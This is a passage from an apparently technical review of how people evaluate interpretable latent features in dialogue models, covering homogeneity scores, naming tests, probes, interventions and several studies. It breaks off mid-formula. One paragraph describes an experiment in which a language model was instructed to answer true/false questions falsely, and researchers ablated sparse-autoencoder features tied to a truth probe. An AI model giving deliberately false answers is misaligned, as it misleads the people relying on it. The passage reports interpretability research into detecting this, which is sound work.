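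### Homogeneity

To calculate homogeneity, researchers put all the utterances with the same latent code into one cluster and compare the clusters with human labels. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, define the score as

h = 1 − H(C|K) / H(C)

Here C is the labelled class of an utterance and K is its cluster. The entropy H(C) measures the uncertainty about the class before one knows the cluster, and H(C|K) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. So h is the fraction of the uncertainty that knowing the cluster removes.

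Take four requests and four informs. The two classes are equally common, so H(C) is 1 bit. Suppose one cluster holds three requests and one inform, and the other holds one request and three informs. The remaining uncertainty in each cluster is

−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits

and h is about 0.19. Now give every utterance a cluster of its own. Each cluster contains only one class, so H(C|K) is 0 and h is 1, although the clusters have grouped nothing.

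Splitting a cluster can never lower homogeneity, and smaller clusters are purer by luck. If one sorts the same eight utterances at random, the average scores are:

| Random clusters | Average homogeneity |
|---|---|
| One cluster of eight | 0 |
| Two clusters of four | 0.11 |
| Four clusters of two | 0.43 |
| Eight clusters of one | 1 |

Four random pairs therefore score higher than the two clusters in the example, even though those clusters partly follow the labels. A homogeneity score means little unless the paper also reports the number of clusters and, ideally, the score of a random grouping.

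In *Learning Interpretable Latent Dialogue Actions With Less Supervision*, Hudeček and Dušek (2022) chose homogeneity partly because they considered it independent of the number of labels. The formula does not include that number, but the expected score still depends on it. In their experiments, random assignment scored 0.20 for system actions on CamRest676 but 0.02 on MultiWOZ, so a model's score of 0.20 would be no better than chance on the first corpus but above chance on the second.

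Rosenberg and Hirschberg pair homogeneity with completeness, which measures how far all the members of a class fall into the same cluster. Its formula is the one for homogeneity with C and K exchanged. The eight single-utterance clusters score only 1/3 for completeness. Zhao and colleagues left completeness out because their prior spreads utterances evenly over all the codes, so a common dialogue act has to be split across several of them. This is a fair reason, since two codes for two kinds of request may both be readable, but leaving completeness out removes the usual check on tiny clusters. The V-measure, the harmonic mean of the two scores, does not fully restore that check, since it still rates the eight single-utterance clusters (0.5) above the two mixed ones (0.19).

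Even a high score with few clusters shows only that the codes predict the labels in one annotation scheme. Homogeneity for complete codes is the same for the readable pair (b1, b2) and its XOR-scrambled version (a1, a2), because both divide the replies into the same four groups.

### Asking people

Zhao and colleagues tested directly whether people could name the latent actions. Two experts saw five randomly chosen utterances from each latent action and gave the action a name that described as many of the utterances as possible. Five crowd workers then saw the name with five different utterances from the same latent action and selected those that fitted. The researchers added some utterances that should not fit, to catch workers who clicked at random.

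The test needs two groups of people because anyone can invent a theme to fit five sentences. The second group checks whether the first group's name for the cluster also fits sentences the first group never saw. If workers in the second group say that most of the new utterances fit the name, and agree with one another more than chance would predict, the cluster has a theme that people can communicate.

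But the name may be too broad. Suppose a code covers the 100 replies in a corpus that give a street address, and an expert names it "gives information". Workers will accept all 100, so the match rate is perfect. If 400 replies in the corpus give information, though, someone relying on the name would expect the code to occur four times as often as it does. Zhao and colleagues' experts named one latent action "requests", which fits many of the things a user says to an assistant.

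In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show how common this weakness is. They examined 18 ways to score a description of a single unit in a vision or language model. In one check, they made a correct description too broad by marking random extra inputs as fitting until twice as many fitted. In another, they made it too narrow by removing half of the inputs that fitted. A sound score should fall both times. The score that looks only at a unit's strongest inputs, as a match rate does, never fell when the description became too broad.

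Only five of the 18 measures clearly passed both checks. One was intersection over union, which is the number of inputs that both activate the unit and fit the description, divided by the number that do either. In the address example, "gives information" scores 100/400, or 0.25, and "gives an address" scores 1. Plain accuracy failed because most units are rarely active. If a model uses 125 codes equally often, each covers 0.8% of utterances, and a name that fits no utterances is still right about 99.2% of them. So workers need to judge many utterances from outside the cluster, including similar ones, and the score has to count their mistakes on these.

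Chang and colleagues devised a test that doesn't require anyone to name the topic. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another. Eight crowd workers saw the six words in random order and picked the one that did not belong. Most people spot "apple" among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. When a topic has no visible theme, people guess, and one guess in six is right. In one topic, whose five most probable words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", 87.5% of the workers picked "taxis" instead of the intruder.

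In a second task, workers saw a document's title and opening alongside four topics, and picked the topic that did not belong to the document. Chang and colleagues ran both tasks on three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 or 150 topics, trained on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model, which allows topics to occur together, generally predicted unseen documents best and did worst with the human judges. Models that predicted better tended to have lower human agreement.

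Chang and colleagues point out that the correlated model may have had a harder test, because an intruder could come from a closely related topic. Their study still establishes that predictive fit is no substitute for asking people, which is a warning for dialogue research, where perplexity is a standard score. It doesn't establish that better prediction makes topics less readable. The word task would also adapt easily to latent actions, by showing people five replies with the same value and one with a different value. The intruder should share the topic of the other five, or people may find it by its subject without noticing what the replies do.

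### Probes

Training a probe doesn't change the model. If the probe predicts the labels of new utterances, the model's internal state contains information about those labels. But the probe may do most of the computation needed to predict them, and the model may not use the information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, address the worry that a probe may learn a labelling itself instead of finding it in the model's state. If a state records exactly which words a sentence contains, a large enough probe can learn almost any labelling from it. They tested this with part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector reflecting its sentence.

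The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
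| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and had far more capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo whose context-reading layers had random weights. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this version and 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 and 31.4 respectively. Without these comparisons, 96.3% would look like strong evidence that the model had learned grammar.

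*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one tag in the control task. The best model for the control task is therefore one that only memorises, and the task looks little like language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. This is likely because the internal state itself makes words easy to identify, in which case the probe is only partly responsible for its success on random tags. Low selectivity therefore raises doubt but doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

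The control should match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states taken from different points in a model's written reasoning. A probe might succeed just by detecting each state's position, so the control gives all states at the same position the same random label. For dialogue acts, one could give all utterances with the same opening word the same random label, since words like "what" and "thanks" reveal a lot about the act.

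A control task cannot show that a model uses the information a probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet a probe recovered the tense of new sentences from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the models' pre-trained word vectors. In a similar test, replacing these with random vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. Likewise, if a dialogue model started from BERT, as PLATO did, a probe could find dialogue acts that the latent variable had no part in learning.

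Probes can also miss internal states that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision models that count objects, swapping some internal states changed the count even though probes could read little about the count from them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the worry to nearly every interpretability method. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's example, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT model with entirely random weights. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If the trained network beats every copy, twenty copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05. This baseline would also suit homogeneity. An untrained recognition network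 probably still groups utterances that share words, so it would be a stricter comparison than random clusters.

### Interventions

To test whether a feature controls the reply, researchers keep the context fixed, change the feature, generate a new reply and check for the change they predicted. If z = 1 means "ask" and z = 2 means "recommend", switching from 1 to 2 should replace "Which part of town would you like?" with the name of a restaurant. The switch should have this effect in many conversations, without changing other things such as the type of food.

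The check is only as reliable as the network used to score the replies. Zhao and colleagues drew a latent action from their policy network, generated a reply, and fed the reply back into the recognition network that had defined the latent actions. They counted a success when the recognition network returned the original action. In one version, they had also trained the decoder to pass this check.

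A high score on this test shows that the decoder and the recognition network agree on how to use a value, but not what the value means. Suppose value 7 stands for replies of nine to twelve words that open with "okay". The decoder can write such replies and the recognition network can detect them, so the score is perfect, although nobody could say what the value means. Drawing the action from the policy network makes the test even easier to pass. After "Thanks, bye", the policy will choose the value for goodbyes, and even a decoder that ignores z would probably say goodbye. A stricter test also sets values that the policy would not have chosen.

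Human judges avoid circular reasoning because they don't use the latent variable to decide what counts as a question. They can read two replies to the same context, without knowing which value of the variable produced each, and pick the one that asks something. A classifier trained on human labels is a cheaper substitute, but it may make mistakes on generated text that differs from its training data.

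Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, add two further safeguards: removing random features for comparison, and checking that the output still makes sense. They told a language model to answer falsely when judging statements true or false, and used a probe that reads truth from its internal state. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rewrite that state as a few active features from a large set, let them remove features one group at a time. Removing features that mattered most to the probe alone changed 6% of the answers, compared with 1% for random features. Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for their estimated influence on the answer changed 13% to 27%. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False". (The last group had an advantage, since the researchers selected it partly for influence.)

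The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. In one test on 800 statements, removing the influential features turned "True" into "False" 86 times and "False" into "True" 4 times, and the answers became no more accurate. The features clearly controlled the output, but it would have been wrong to call them "deception features" and expect honest answers after removing them.

Failed interventions are ambiguous too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a network may have several routes to the same behaviour, so blocking one changes nothing. In a dialogue model, z may encode the act correctly, but changing z has no effect on the reply if the decoder infers the same act from the context.

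## What do people find when they inspect features learned from dialogue?

Zhao and colleagues ran three of these tests on the same two models, DI-VAE and DI-VST. They compared the latent codes with human labels, asked people to name the codes, and checked whether generated replies followed them. DI-VAE learns its codes by reconstructing an utterance, while DI-VST learns them by predicting the utterances immediately before and after it.

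### Similar words or similar neighbours

The homogeneity scores show how far the codes follow four sets of human labels:

| Labels | DI-VAE (reconstructs) | DI-VST (predicts neighbours) |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard dialogue acts | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Switchboard call topics | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| DailyDialog dialogue acts | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| DailyDialog emotions | 0.09 | 0.12 |

DI-VAE learns codes for reconstructing an utterance's words, so utterances with similar wording tend to share a code. DI-VST learns codes for predicting what came before and what comes next, so utterances used at the same point in a conversation tend to share a code even if their wording differs. Which grouping scores better depends on how people defined the labels.

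DailyDialog has only five broad dialogue acts. A question can contain almost any words, but an answer usually follows it, so the neighbouring utterances are good evidence of its act. Switchboard has 42 acts, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that telling them apart depends more on the words of the utterance itself.

The design of the Switchboard labels supports this. Their designers hoped to improve speech recognition, and *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* acknowledges a bias towards categories that differ in wording or syntax. For example, "Do you have to have any special training?" and "So you can afford to get a house?" get different labels because only the first has the word order of a question. Both invite a yes or a no, so a model that groups utterances by their neighbours could reasonably merge them, which would lower its homogeneity.

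DI-VAE also has an advantage on backchannels. They make up 19% of Switchboard utterances, and 81% of them are just "uh-huh", "yeah" or "right". But neither model can fully separate them from other acts, because the recognition network receives a "yeah" without its context.

DI-VAE's codes could reach a homogeneity of 0.48 without distinguishing most of Switchboard's 42 dialogue acts. Suppose a model sorted the utterances perfectly into three groups: statements and opinions (49% of utterances), backchannels (19%) and everything else (32%). Knowing an utterance's group would remove about 1.49 bits of uncertainty about its act. The total uncertainty, calculated from the published frequencies of the 42 acts, is about 3.2 bits, so the homogeneity would be about 0.47. DI-VAE's codes probably make some finer distinctions and some mistakes.

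The low topic scores are more surprising, since a code that has to reproduce words might be expected to encode mainly topic. One explanation is that each topic label applies to a whole call, which averages 59 utterances, and many of those utterances, such as "uh-huh", would fit any topic. DI-VST may do slightly better because neighbouring utterances usually share a topic.

There is little sign that DI-VAE learned anything about emotion. *Dispersed Exponential Family Mixture VAEs for Interpretable Text Generation* (2019) repeats the DailyDialog test with several other models. One had a discrete code with almost no information about the utterance (mutual information of 0.03), but it still scored 0.08 for emotion, compared with 0.09 for DI-VAE.

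The best unlabelled model in that comparison reached 0.16 for emotion and 0.23 for acts. It combines a categorical variable with a continuous one and adds a term to keep the categories from merging. Its act score is below DI-VST's 0.34, so for broad acts, changing what the model had to predict helped more than this improvement to the model.

### Names that other people accept

Labels can only show whether a code matches categories someone has already written down. Zhao and colleagues used the two-group naming test to find out whether the codes had themes that people could agree on. They ran it on Stanford Multi-Domain, in which people talk to an in-car assistant.

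| Model | Agreement between the two experts | Utterances that workers matched to the name | Agreement among workers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI-VAE | 85.6% | 71.3% | 0.52 |
| DI-VST | 93.3% | 74.9% | 0.48 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The workers' scores are moderate. The students who labelled Switchboard reached 0.80, but they had a different task and a written scheme.

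So people can largely make sense of the codes. A name based on five utterances fitted most of the next five, but more than a quarter of the utterances did not fit. These are averages over all the codes, so every code might be about three-quarters coherent, or three-quarters of the codes might be perfect and the rest incoherent. Anyone relying on the codes would need to know which is the case.

The published examples show the same difference between learning from an utterance's own words and learning from its neighbouring utterances. The experts named one DI-VAE code "scheduling", and both of its sample utterances begin "okay, scheduling a". They named a DI-VST code "ask schedule info", and its samples are a "when is" question and an instruction that begins "tell me when". These two differ in form but share a purpose, which is what a latent action should capture.

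Another DI-VST code, named "requests", had the samples "how about other coffee?" and "11 am please". The second sounds like an answer to a question about the time, which most annotation schemes would label as informing. A worker might reasonably accept it as a request because of the "please", so the match rate would not reveal the problem.

In a similar test in the 2019 follow-up, three annotators rated how consistently new utterances fitted the names given by experts. The average rating was 3.08 for DI-VAE and 3.35 for the new model, a statistically significant but modest difference.

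### Replies that follow the code

Zhao and colleagues next generated replies from the codes and measured attribute accuracy, which is how often the recognition network assigned a reply the same code the decoder had used to generate it. They tested an ordinary decoder and one with extra training to improve this accuracy.

| Corpus | DI-VAE codes | DI-VAE, extra training | DI-VST codes | DI-VST, extra training |
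|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Multi-Domain | 93.5% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| DailyDialog | 88.4% | 93.6% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| Switchboard | 84.7% | 94.6% | 57.3% | 61.3% |

Even a score of 94.8% shows only that the decoder and the recognition network agree. On DailyDialog, DI-VST's codes follow human act labels nearly twice as well as DI-VAE's, but replies match DI-VST's codes less often. Zhao and colleagues explain that DI-VAE learns its codes by reconstructing sentences, so the codes hold information a decoder needs to produce a sentence. A code for what people tend to say at a given point in a conversation gives the decoder less of that information. The model whose codes best match human labels could therefore be the one whose codes are harder to express in a reply.

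Zhao and colleagues give another reason for the 57.3% on Switchboard. After a short utterance in that corpus, the same speaker may continue or the other may take over, whereas speakers in the other two corpora alternate.

However, DI-VST's codes are easier to predict. On Stanford Multi-Domain, the policy network predicted the real reply's code correctly 75.5% of the time with DI-VST and 51.5% with DI-VAE. The gap was smaller on DailyDialog (47.5% and 35.8%) and very small on Switchboard (33.2% and 31.7%).

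DI-VAE's codes make finer distinctions than DI-VST's, which gives the policy more ways to choose badly. For example, when a user asks, "Where does my friend live?", the policy with DI-VST assigns 0.93 probability to a code that the experts named "give loc info", and the system replies with an address for Jill. With DI-VAE, the code with the same name gets only 0.34, and one of the replies it produces gives the distance to a Comfort Inn. Another DI-VAE code, "give user info", gets 0.22 and produces the user's own address.

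### States that depend on the conversation

A code computed from one utterance can't show what stage a conversation has reached. In *Unsupervised Dialog Structure Learning*, Shi, Zhao and Yu (2019) tried to learn the stages of a conversation and how conversations usually move between them. They wanted a graph that a person could read, like the flow charts engineers draw by hand for a booking service.

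They used a variational recurrent neural network (VRNN), which is a chain of VAEs, one for each step of a sequence. A recurrent network links the steps by carrying forward a summary, h, of everything so far. Here each step is an exchange, made of a user utterance and the system's response. The recognition network takes h and the exchange as input and outputs one of N states. The decoder reconstructs the exchange from that state and h, and the recurrent network then updates h for the next step.

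Shi and colleagues built the graph by counting how often one state follows another. If state 2 occurs 100 times and state 5 follows it 40 times, the arrow from 2 to 5 gets a probability of 0.4. They drew only arrows with a probability of at least 0.2. In a variant called DD-VRNN, the prior probability of the next state depends only on the current state, so training produces the transition table directly. In both versions, experts read the exchanges assigned to each state and then named it.

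In the graph for CamRest676, the main path went from looking for a restaurant to getting its address and phone number, then to saying thank you. The graph also separated replies that presented a match from replies that reported none. For simulated weather conversations, the main path went from asking about the weather to giving a place and time, then to looking up the report.

The model did not learn separate states for food type, area and price range. Users often gave several of these in a single utterance, and each exchange gets only one state, so there was little basis for a separate "asks about price" state. Because this limit comes from using the exchange as the unit, a different training objective would not remove it.

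The graph also had two "thank you" states. People say thank you in the middle of the conversation, after getting the restaurant's details, and again at the end, when the system asks whether they need anything else. The wording is nearly the same, so having two states looks like a mistake to anyone who hasn't read the exchanges.

A clearer case comes from two conversations in the weather data in which the user says "Weather this morning" and the system replies "I believe you said this morning." In the first, the user is answering a question about the date. In the second, the user already has a report for tomorrow and wants another. The VRNN put the first exchange in a state that the experts named "provide place and time" and the second in one they named "additional time request". K-means, a standard clustering method, grouped them together because it compared only the wording.

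So a recognition network can use the context and still learn a state whose meaning stays constant, as with the "accept" example earlier.

The average effect of context was small, though. Shi and colleagues measured how much the wording of exchanges in a cluster overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical word use. The exchanges scored 0.536 with K-means and 0.357 with the VRNN, so the VRNN relied much less on surface wording. The scores for the conversations leading up to them were much closer, at 0.320 with K-means and 0.351 with the VRNN.

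Shi and colleagues also compared their models with hidden Markov models, an older method in which each state depends only on the one before. The VRNNs predicted unseen conversations better at every number of states tested. But a VRNN's decoder also receives the summary h, which a hidden Markov model lacks, so the improvement could come from h rather than from better states. The evidence that people can interpret the states therefore comes mostly from the experts' reading of the graphs, and no second group checked the names.

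Shi and colleagues found the graph useful for training a restaurant system by trial and error on simulated users. With an extra reward for following the learned transitions, the system learned faster and succeeded more often than one with the usual reward for finishing the task. But experts first had to merge the states into four categories that matched the system's actions: asking for details, presenting results, giving restaurant information and closing. They also combined the two "thank you" states into one as part of this merging.

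Later studies compared what this kind of model learned with a known dialogue structure. In *Structured Attention for Unsupervised Dialogue Structure Induction*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used simulated conversations about buses, restaurants, weather and films, for which they could recover the true transition probabilities. Their models learned ten states, which need not match the true number, so they used the overlap between learned and true states to convert the learned transitions into transitions between true states. They then measured how far these were from the true probabilities. VRNN-based models came closer to the true structure than K-means did, and a version that could select relevant earlier turns came closer still. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless call formal evaluation of such structures an unsolved question.

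In *Using Domain Knowledge to Guide Dialog Structure Induction* (2024), Pryor, Yuan and colleagues compared DD-VRNN's states with true labels using adjusted mutual information. This score is 0 for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match, and unlike homogeneity, it doesn't rise simply because a model has many clusters. They also trained a linear probe on a layer inside the model.

| Conversations | Match between states and labels | Probe accuracy |
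|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ, computer-generated | 0.451 | 0.804 |
| Schema-Guided Dialogue, computer-generated | 0.553 | 0.949 |
| Schema-Guided Dialogue, reworded by people | 0.448 | 0.661 |

The states matched the labels far better than chance but far from perfectly. Both scores fell when people reworded the computer-generated utterances, which suggests that tests on simulated dialogue overstate how well these methods would work on real conversations. The two columns use different scales, but a probe accuracy of 0.949 shows that the model can contain a lot of information about acts and domains that someone reading only its states would miss.

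### Actions in a task-oriented system

Each of Shi and colleagues' states covers both a user's utterance and the system's response, so it doesn't isolate the system's action. Hudeček and Dušek adapted the same architecture to model the two turns separately, with an ordinary autoencoder for the user's turn and a VAE with categorical latent variables for the system's. By default, the VAE has ten of these variables with twenty values each.

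A restaurant service also needs facts from a database, so the model trains on transcripts with extra turns that contain database queries and their results, inserted before the replies that need them. The queries are the only annotation. Hudeček and Dušek had in mind a call centre that keeps transcripts and logs of what its staff looked up but can't afford to label every turn. In the experiment, they reconstructed the queries from the corpora's human labels, so the queries were probably cleaner than those in a real log.

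To see whether the latent variables predicted the system's action, they trained a decision tree on them. A decision tree asks a series of simple questions, such as whether the third variable has the value 12, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. CamRest676 has no action labels, so the researchers wrote rules to create them. The accuracies were:

| Input to the tree | CamRest676 action | MultiWOZ domain | MultiWOZ action |
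|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the commonest class) | 0.417 | 0.327 | 0.316 |
| VHRED (continuous latent variable) | 0.521 | 0.357 | 0.323 |
| GPT-2 (pre-trained language model) | 0.650 | 0.601 | 0.552 |
| Categorical latent variables | 0.753 | 0.704 | 0.691 |

A decision tree with at most four questions in a row still reached 73% on CamRest676. A person can follow every step of such a tree, which makes it easier to read than most probes.

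The comparison with GPT-2 is not entirely fair, because a decision tree tests one number at a time. This suits categorical variables but not a representation that spreads each feature over many numbers, like the rotated code discussed earlier. A linear probe might have found much more in GPT-2. The tree also doesn't show that each latent variable has its own meaning, since it can recover an action from an XOR-style code by testing two variables in turn.

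One expert then did the tree's task by hand, reading sample utterances for each complete code and assigning the code an action. Hudeček and Dušek applied these labels to new replies, and the labels were correct 58.7% of the time, compared with 41.7% for always guessing the most common action and 75.3% for the tree.

Part of this gap probably comes from the method, because the tree learned from labels and could use each variable separately, while the expert could only name complete codes. Ten variables with twenty values each allow about ten trillion codes, so some new replies may have had a code that the expert never saw. Only one expert named the codes, so we also can't know whether another would have chosen the same names.

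Homogeneity scores show how much of this depended on the dialogue model. Hudeček and Dušek compared the model's codes with K-means clusters of sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a pre-trained model that places sentences with similar meanings close together.

| Labels | Latent codes | Clustered sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| CamRest676 actions | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| MultiWOZ domains | 0.39 | 0.30 |
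| MultiWOZ actions | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The latent codes had a clear advantage on the small restaurant corpus but almost none on MultiWOZ actions. Clustering the MultiWOZ sentences would have grouped replies by action almost as well, without a dialogue model.

### Attention lets the decoder bypass the code

Hudeček and Dušek also built a version with attention, which gives the decoder direct access to the user's words as it generates each word of the reply. This helps with details like restaurant names, which ten categorical variables can hardly store, but it also lets the decoder get information without using the latent variables.

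| Measure | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| CamRest676: mutual information between code and reply | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| CamRest676: decision-tree accuracy for actions | 0.753 | 0.616 |
| CamRest676: correct entity, where a reply names one | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| MultiWOZ: mutual information between code and reply | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| MultiWOZ: decision-tree accuracy for actions | 0.691 | 0.664 |
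| MultiWOZ: correct entity, where a reply names one | 0.05 | 0.08 |

On CamRest676, attention more than tripled the rate of correct entities but made the codes less informative about the action. A designer who cared only about reply quality would choose attention and get a system that is harder to inspect.

On MultiWOZ, attention removed about four-fifths of the information that the code and the reply shared, but the tree's accuracy fell by less than three points. The code still predicted which action was appropriate, but the generated words had little to do with the code. The tree's accuracy alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the code was a good guide to the system's behaviour.

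Readable codes also didn't make the system good at its job. A dialogue counts as a success if the system captures everything the user specified and provides everything the user asked for. Without attention, the system succeeded in 28% of CamRest676 dialogues and 10% of MultiWOZ dialogues, compared with 73% and 85% for a supervised system. (The supervised system also used a large pre-trained language model, so the labels can't account for the whole gap.)

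On MultiWOZ, the low-scoring system correctly chose whether to query the database 98% of the time. It often picked the right kind of detail but got the detail itself wrong. In one CamRest676 example, from the version with attention, the database returned Pizza Express on Regent Street, but the system recommended Pizza Hut Cherry Hinton. The action, offering a restaurant, was correct. A person monitoring the latent action would not have noticed the error, because a code for the action doesn't specify which restaurant the system will offer.

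### Are the features unrecognisable?

Models trained without labels repeatedly learned broad acts such as requesting, offering and thanking, the main stages of a task, and domains such as hotels and trains. "Unrecognisable" is therefore too strong as a general description. *HyLaT* (2026) reports a similar result for a very different system, in which the hidden messages that language-model agents send one another cluster by subject area without subject labels, although the evidence for this is a plot.

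Features learned from MultiWOZ capture domain better than features learned from Switchboard capture topic, probably because the conversations differ. MultiWOZ has only seven domains, each with its own vocabulary and its own things to ask for, and most replies serve the task. Switchboard callers chat freely, and much of what they say would fit any subject. A feature is more likely to be readable if it affects the words of most utterances or what people say next. Emotion and call topic do neither reliably in these corpora, and the distinction between asking about price and asking about area disappears when people mention both at once.

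A low score for emotion means that a code didn't track emotion, not that people inspected it and couldn't make sense of it. The code might still have a theme that nobody thought to label, which only a naming study could find. Zhao and colleagues ran their naming study on task-oriented dialogue, where themes are probably easiest to spot. Nobody in these studies asked people to name the codes learned from Switchboard, so whether people would recognise features learned from ordinary chat remains largely untested.

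The word fits individual variables better. In all three studies, people named complete codes or states, and no one tested whether a single variable within a code had its own meaning. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples suggests that it may not. They turned one sentence into another by changing DI-VAE's variables one at a time, and a single change turned "So you can keep track of all the credit cards" into "So you kind of look at the credit union". The verb and the object both changed, and it's hard to name what that variable controls.

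More recent work on grouping conversations has largely moved away from these models. *Dialog2Flow* (2024) extracts the flow of a dialogue from sentence embeddings trained to place utterances with similar actions close together. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025), a language model, rather than experts, describes each cluster of conversations and decides which clusters to merge. This makes it practical to name thousands of clusters, but the names, like those from experts, need to be checked against new members of each cluster.

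## Do unlabelled features steer the reply and improve the dialogue?

A feature may be useful even if people can't interpret it. We can ask whether replies get better when the model has the feature, and whether changing the feature changes the reply.

In *Improving the Dialogue Generation Consistency via Self-supervised Learning* (2019), Zhang, Gao and colleagues ran both tests at Microsoft. They wanted a chatbot to stay on topic and keep a consistent persona, so that it wouldn't say it lived in London in one reply and in Paris in the next.

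### Topic and persona features

A transcript records which utterances come from the same conversation and which come from the same speaker, so it can supply training targets without labels. To learn topic features, a network takes two utterances, turns each into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and predicts whether they come from the same conversation. To learn persona features, it takes two utterances from one conversation and predicts whether the same person wrote both. The two people in a conversation are usually discussing the same thing, so the network has to rely on how they write.

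Matching pairs had to be more than four turns apart. Otherwise the network could have learned that "Fine" tends to follow "How are you?", which has little to do with topic or persona.

On Twitter conversations, the guesses were right about 75% of the time for topic and 60% for persona, where chance is 50%. On MetaLWOz, a collection of task-oriented conversations, persona was easier to guess (85%, against 67% for topic). In each of these conversations, one person plays the user and the other plays the bot, so the two write quite differently.

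Several features tended to respond to the same topic, so Zhang and colleagues added a decorrelation loss:

loss = Σ M_jk², summed over all pairs of different features j and k

Here M_jk is the correlation between features j and k across a training batch. The loss reduced the mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.16. Having fewer duplicate features leaves a reader with less to interpret, but it doesn't make each feature meaningful. In the earlier travel-booking example, the loss is zero for both the readable act and topic bits and the XOR-scrambled bits, because the bits within each code are uncorrelated.

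To see what a feature had learned, Zhang and colleagues listed the words and phrases whose sentences gave it the highest average value. One topic feature had "striker", "arsenal" and "champions league", and another had "netflix", "episodes" and "of thrones". Both topics are easy to name. One persona feature had "can u", "how do i" and "where is", while another had "yea", "great" and "sounds like a plan". A reader might name these "asking" and "agreeing", which are dialogue acts rather than traits of a person. The lists are selected examples, and no second group of people checked whether names for the features fitted new sentences.

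### Better replies, but weak control

The chatbot's decoder received these features along with the encoded context. The feature values for a new reply came from a weighted average over the earlier utterances. An extra training term rewarded replies whose features matched those the decoder received.

Judges compared replies to 500 Twitter contexts, with four judges for each pair of replies. The table shows how often they preferred the new model and how often they preferred the alternative. The remaining judgements were neutral.

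| Alternative | Topic consistency | Persona consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain encoder-decoder | 45.2% to 32.5% | 41.0% to 29.2% |
| Model given each speaker's identity | 40.1% to 36.9% | 35.7% to 30.3% |
| Replies by people | 21.5% to 51.7% | 21.4% to 45.3% |

The judges often disagreed (their agreement beyond chance was only 0.168), so the narrow lead over the second model is somewhat uncertain. However, that model requires the speaker's identity and many of their earlier utterances, while the self-supervised features require neither.

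Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the topic features, which fits the results on only one of their two corpora. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how much a model's wording overlaps with the reply a person actually gave. On MetaLWOz, it rose from 3.9 to 5.6 with topic features and to 5.8 when persona features were added. On Twitter, it rose from 2.83 to 3.01 and then to 3.31, so the persona features added more.

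The second test was whether switching a feature on would change the reply. In one example, two people are talking about "the game", and switching on a sport feature produces replies about school football and being the best player in the league. But in 2,000 tests, the feature that Zhang and colleagues switched on was active in the generated reply only about 17% of the time. That figure may overstate how much control switching gives, because they don't report how often the feature would have been active anyway.

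They suggest that the model had learned not to express a feature that would be unnatural in the context, though they say this needs testing. This would help explain why attribute accuracy was much higher in Zhao and colleagues' 2018 study, where a policy chose codes to suit the conversation. The decoder also receives the context, so it may rely on that instead of the code.

The judges rated a version with continuous features, while the switching test used a version whose features were on or off. The two results don't contradict each other. A topic feature can improve replies by summarising what the conversation is about, even if a person can't use it to change the subject.

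Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that combining and aligning supervised and unsupervised features should improve both the features and their interpretability.

### Choosing an action instead of a word

Reinforcement learning can directly teach a chatbot to complete a task, which training it to imitate people doesn't do. The system tries out replies, receives a reward if the dialogue succeeds, and becomes more likely to make the choices that led to the reward. The designers have to decide what counts as a choice.

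Reinforcement learning is hard when an end-to-end model treats each word as an action, which is the obvious approach. Suppose a dialogue has eight system replies of 15 words each and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The system then makes 120 choices, each from 1,000 options, and may get only one reward at the end, so it is hard to tell which choices led to it. Changing word probabilities also changes the system's language, and nothing in the reward requires that language to stay comprehensible.

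With a latent action, the system makes one choice per reply. The two training signals are

words: Σ_t Σ_j R_tj ∇ log p(w_tj | earlier words, c_t)

latent actions: Σ_t R_t ∇ log p(z_t | c_t)

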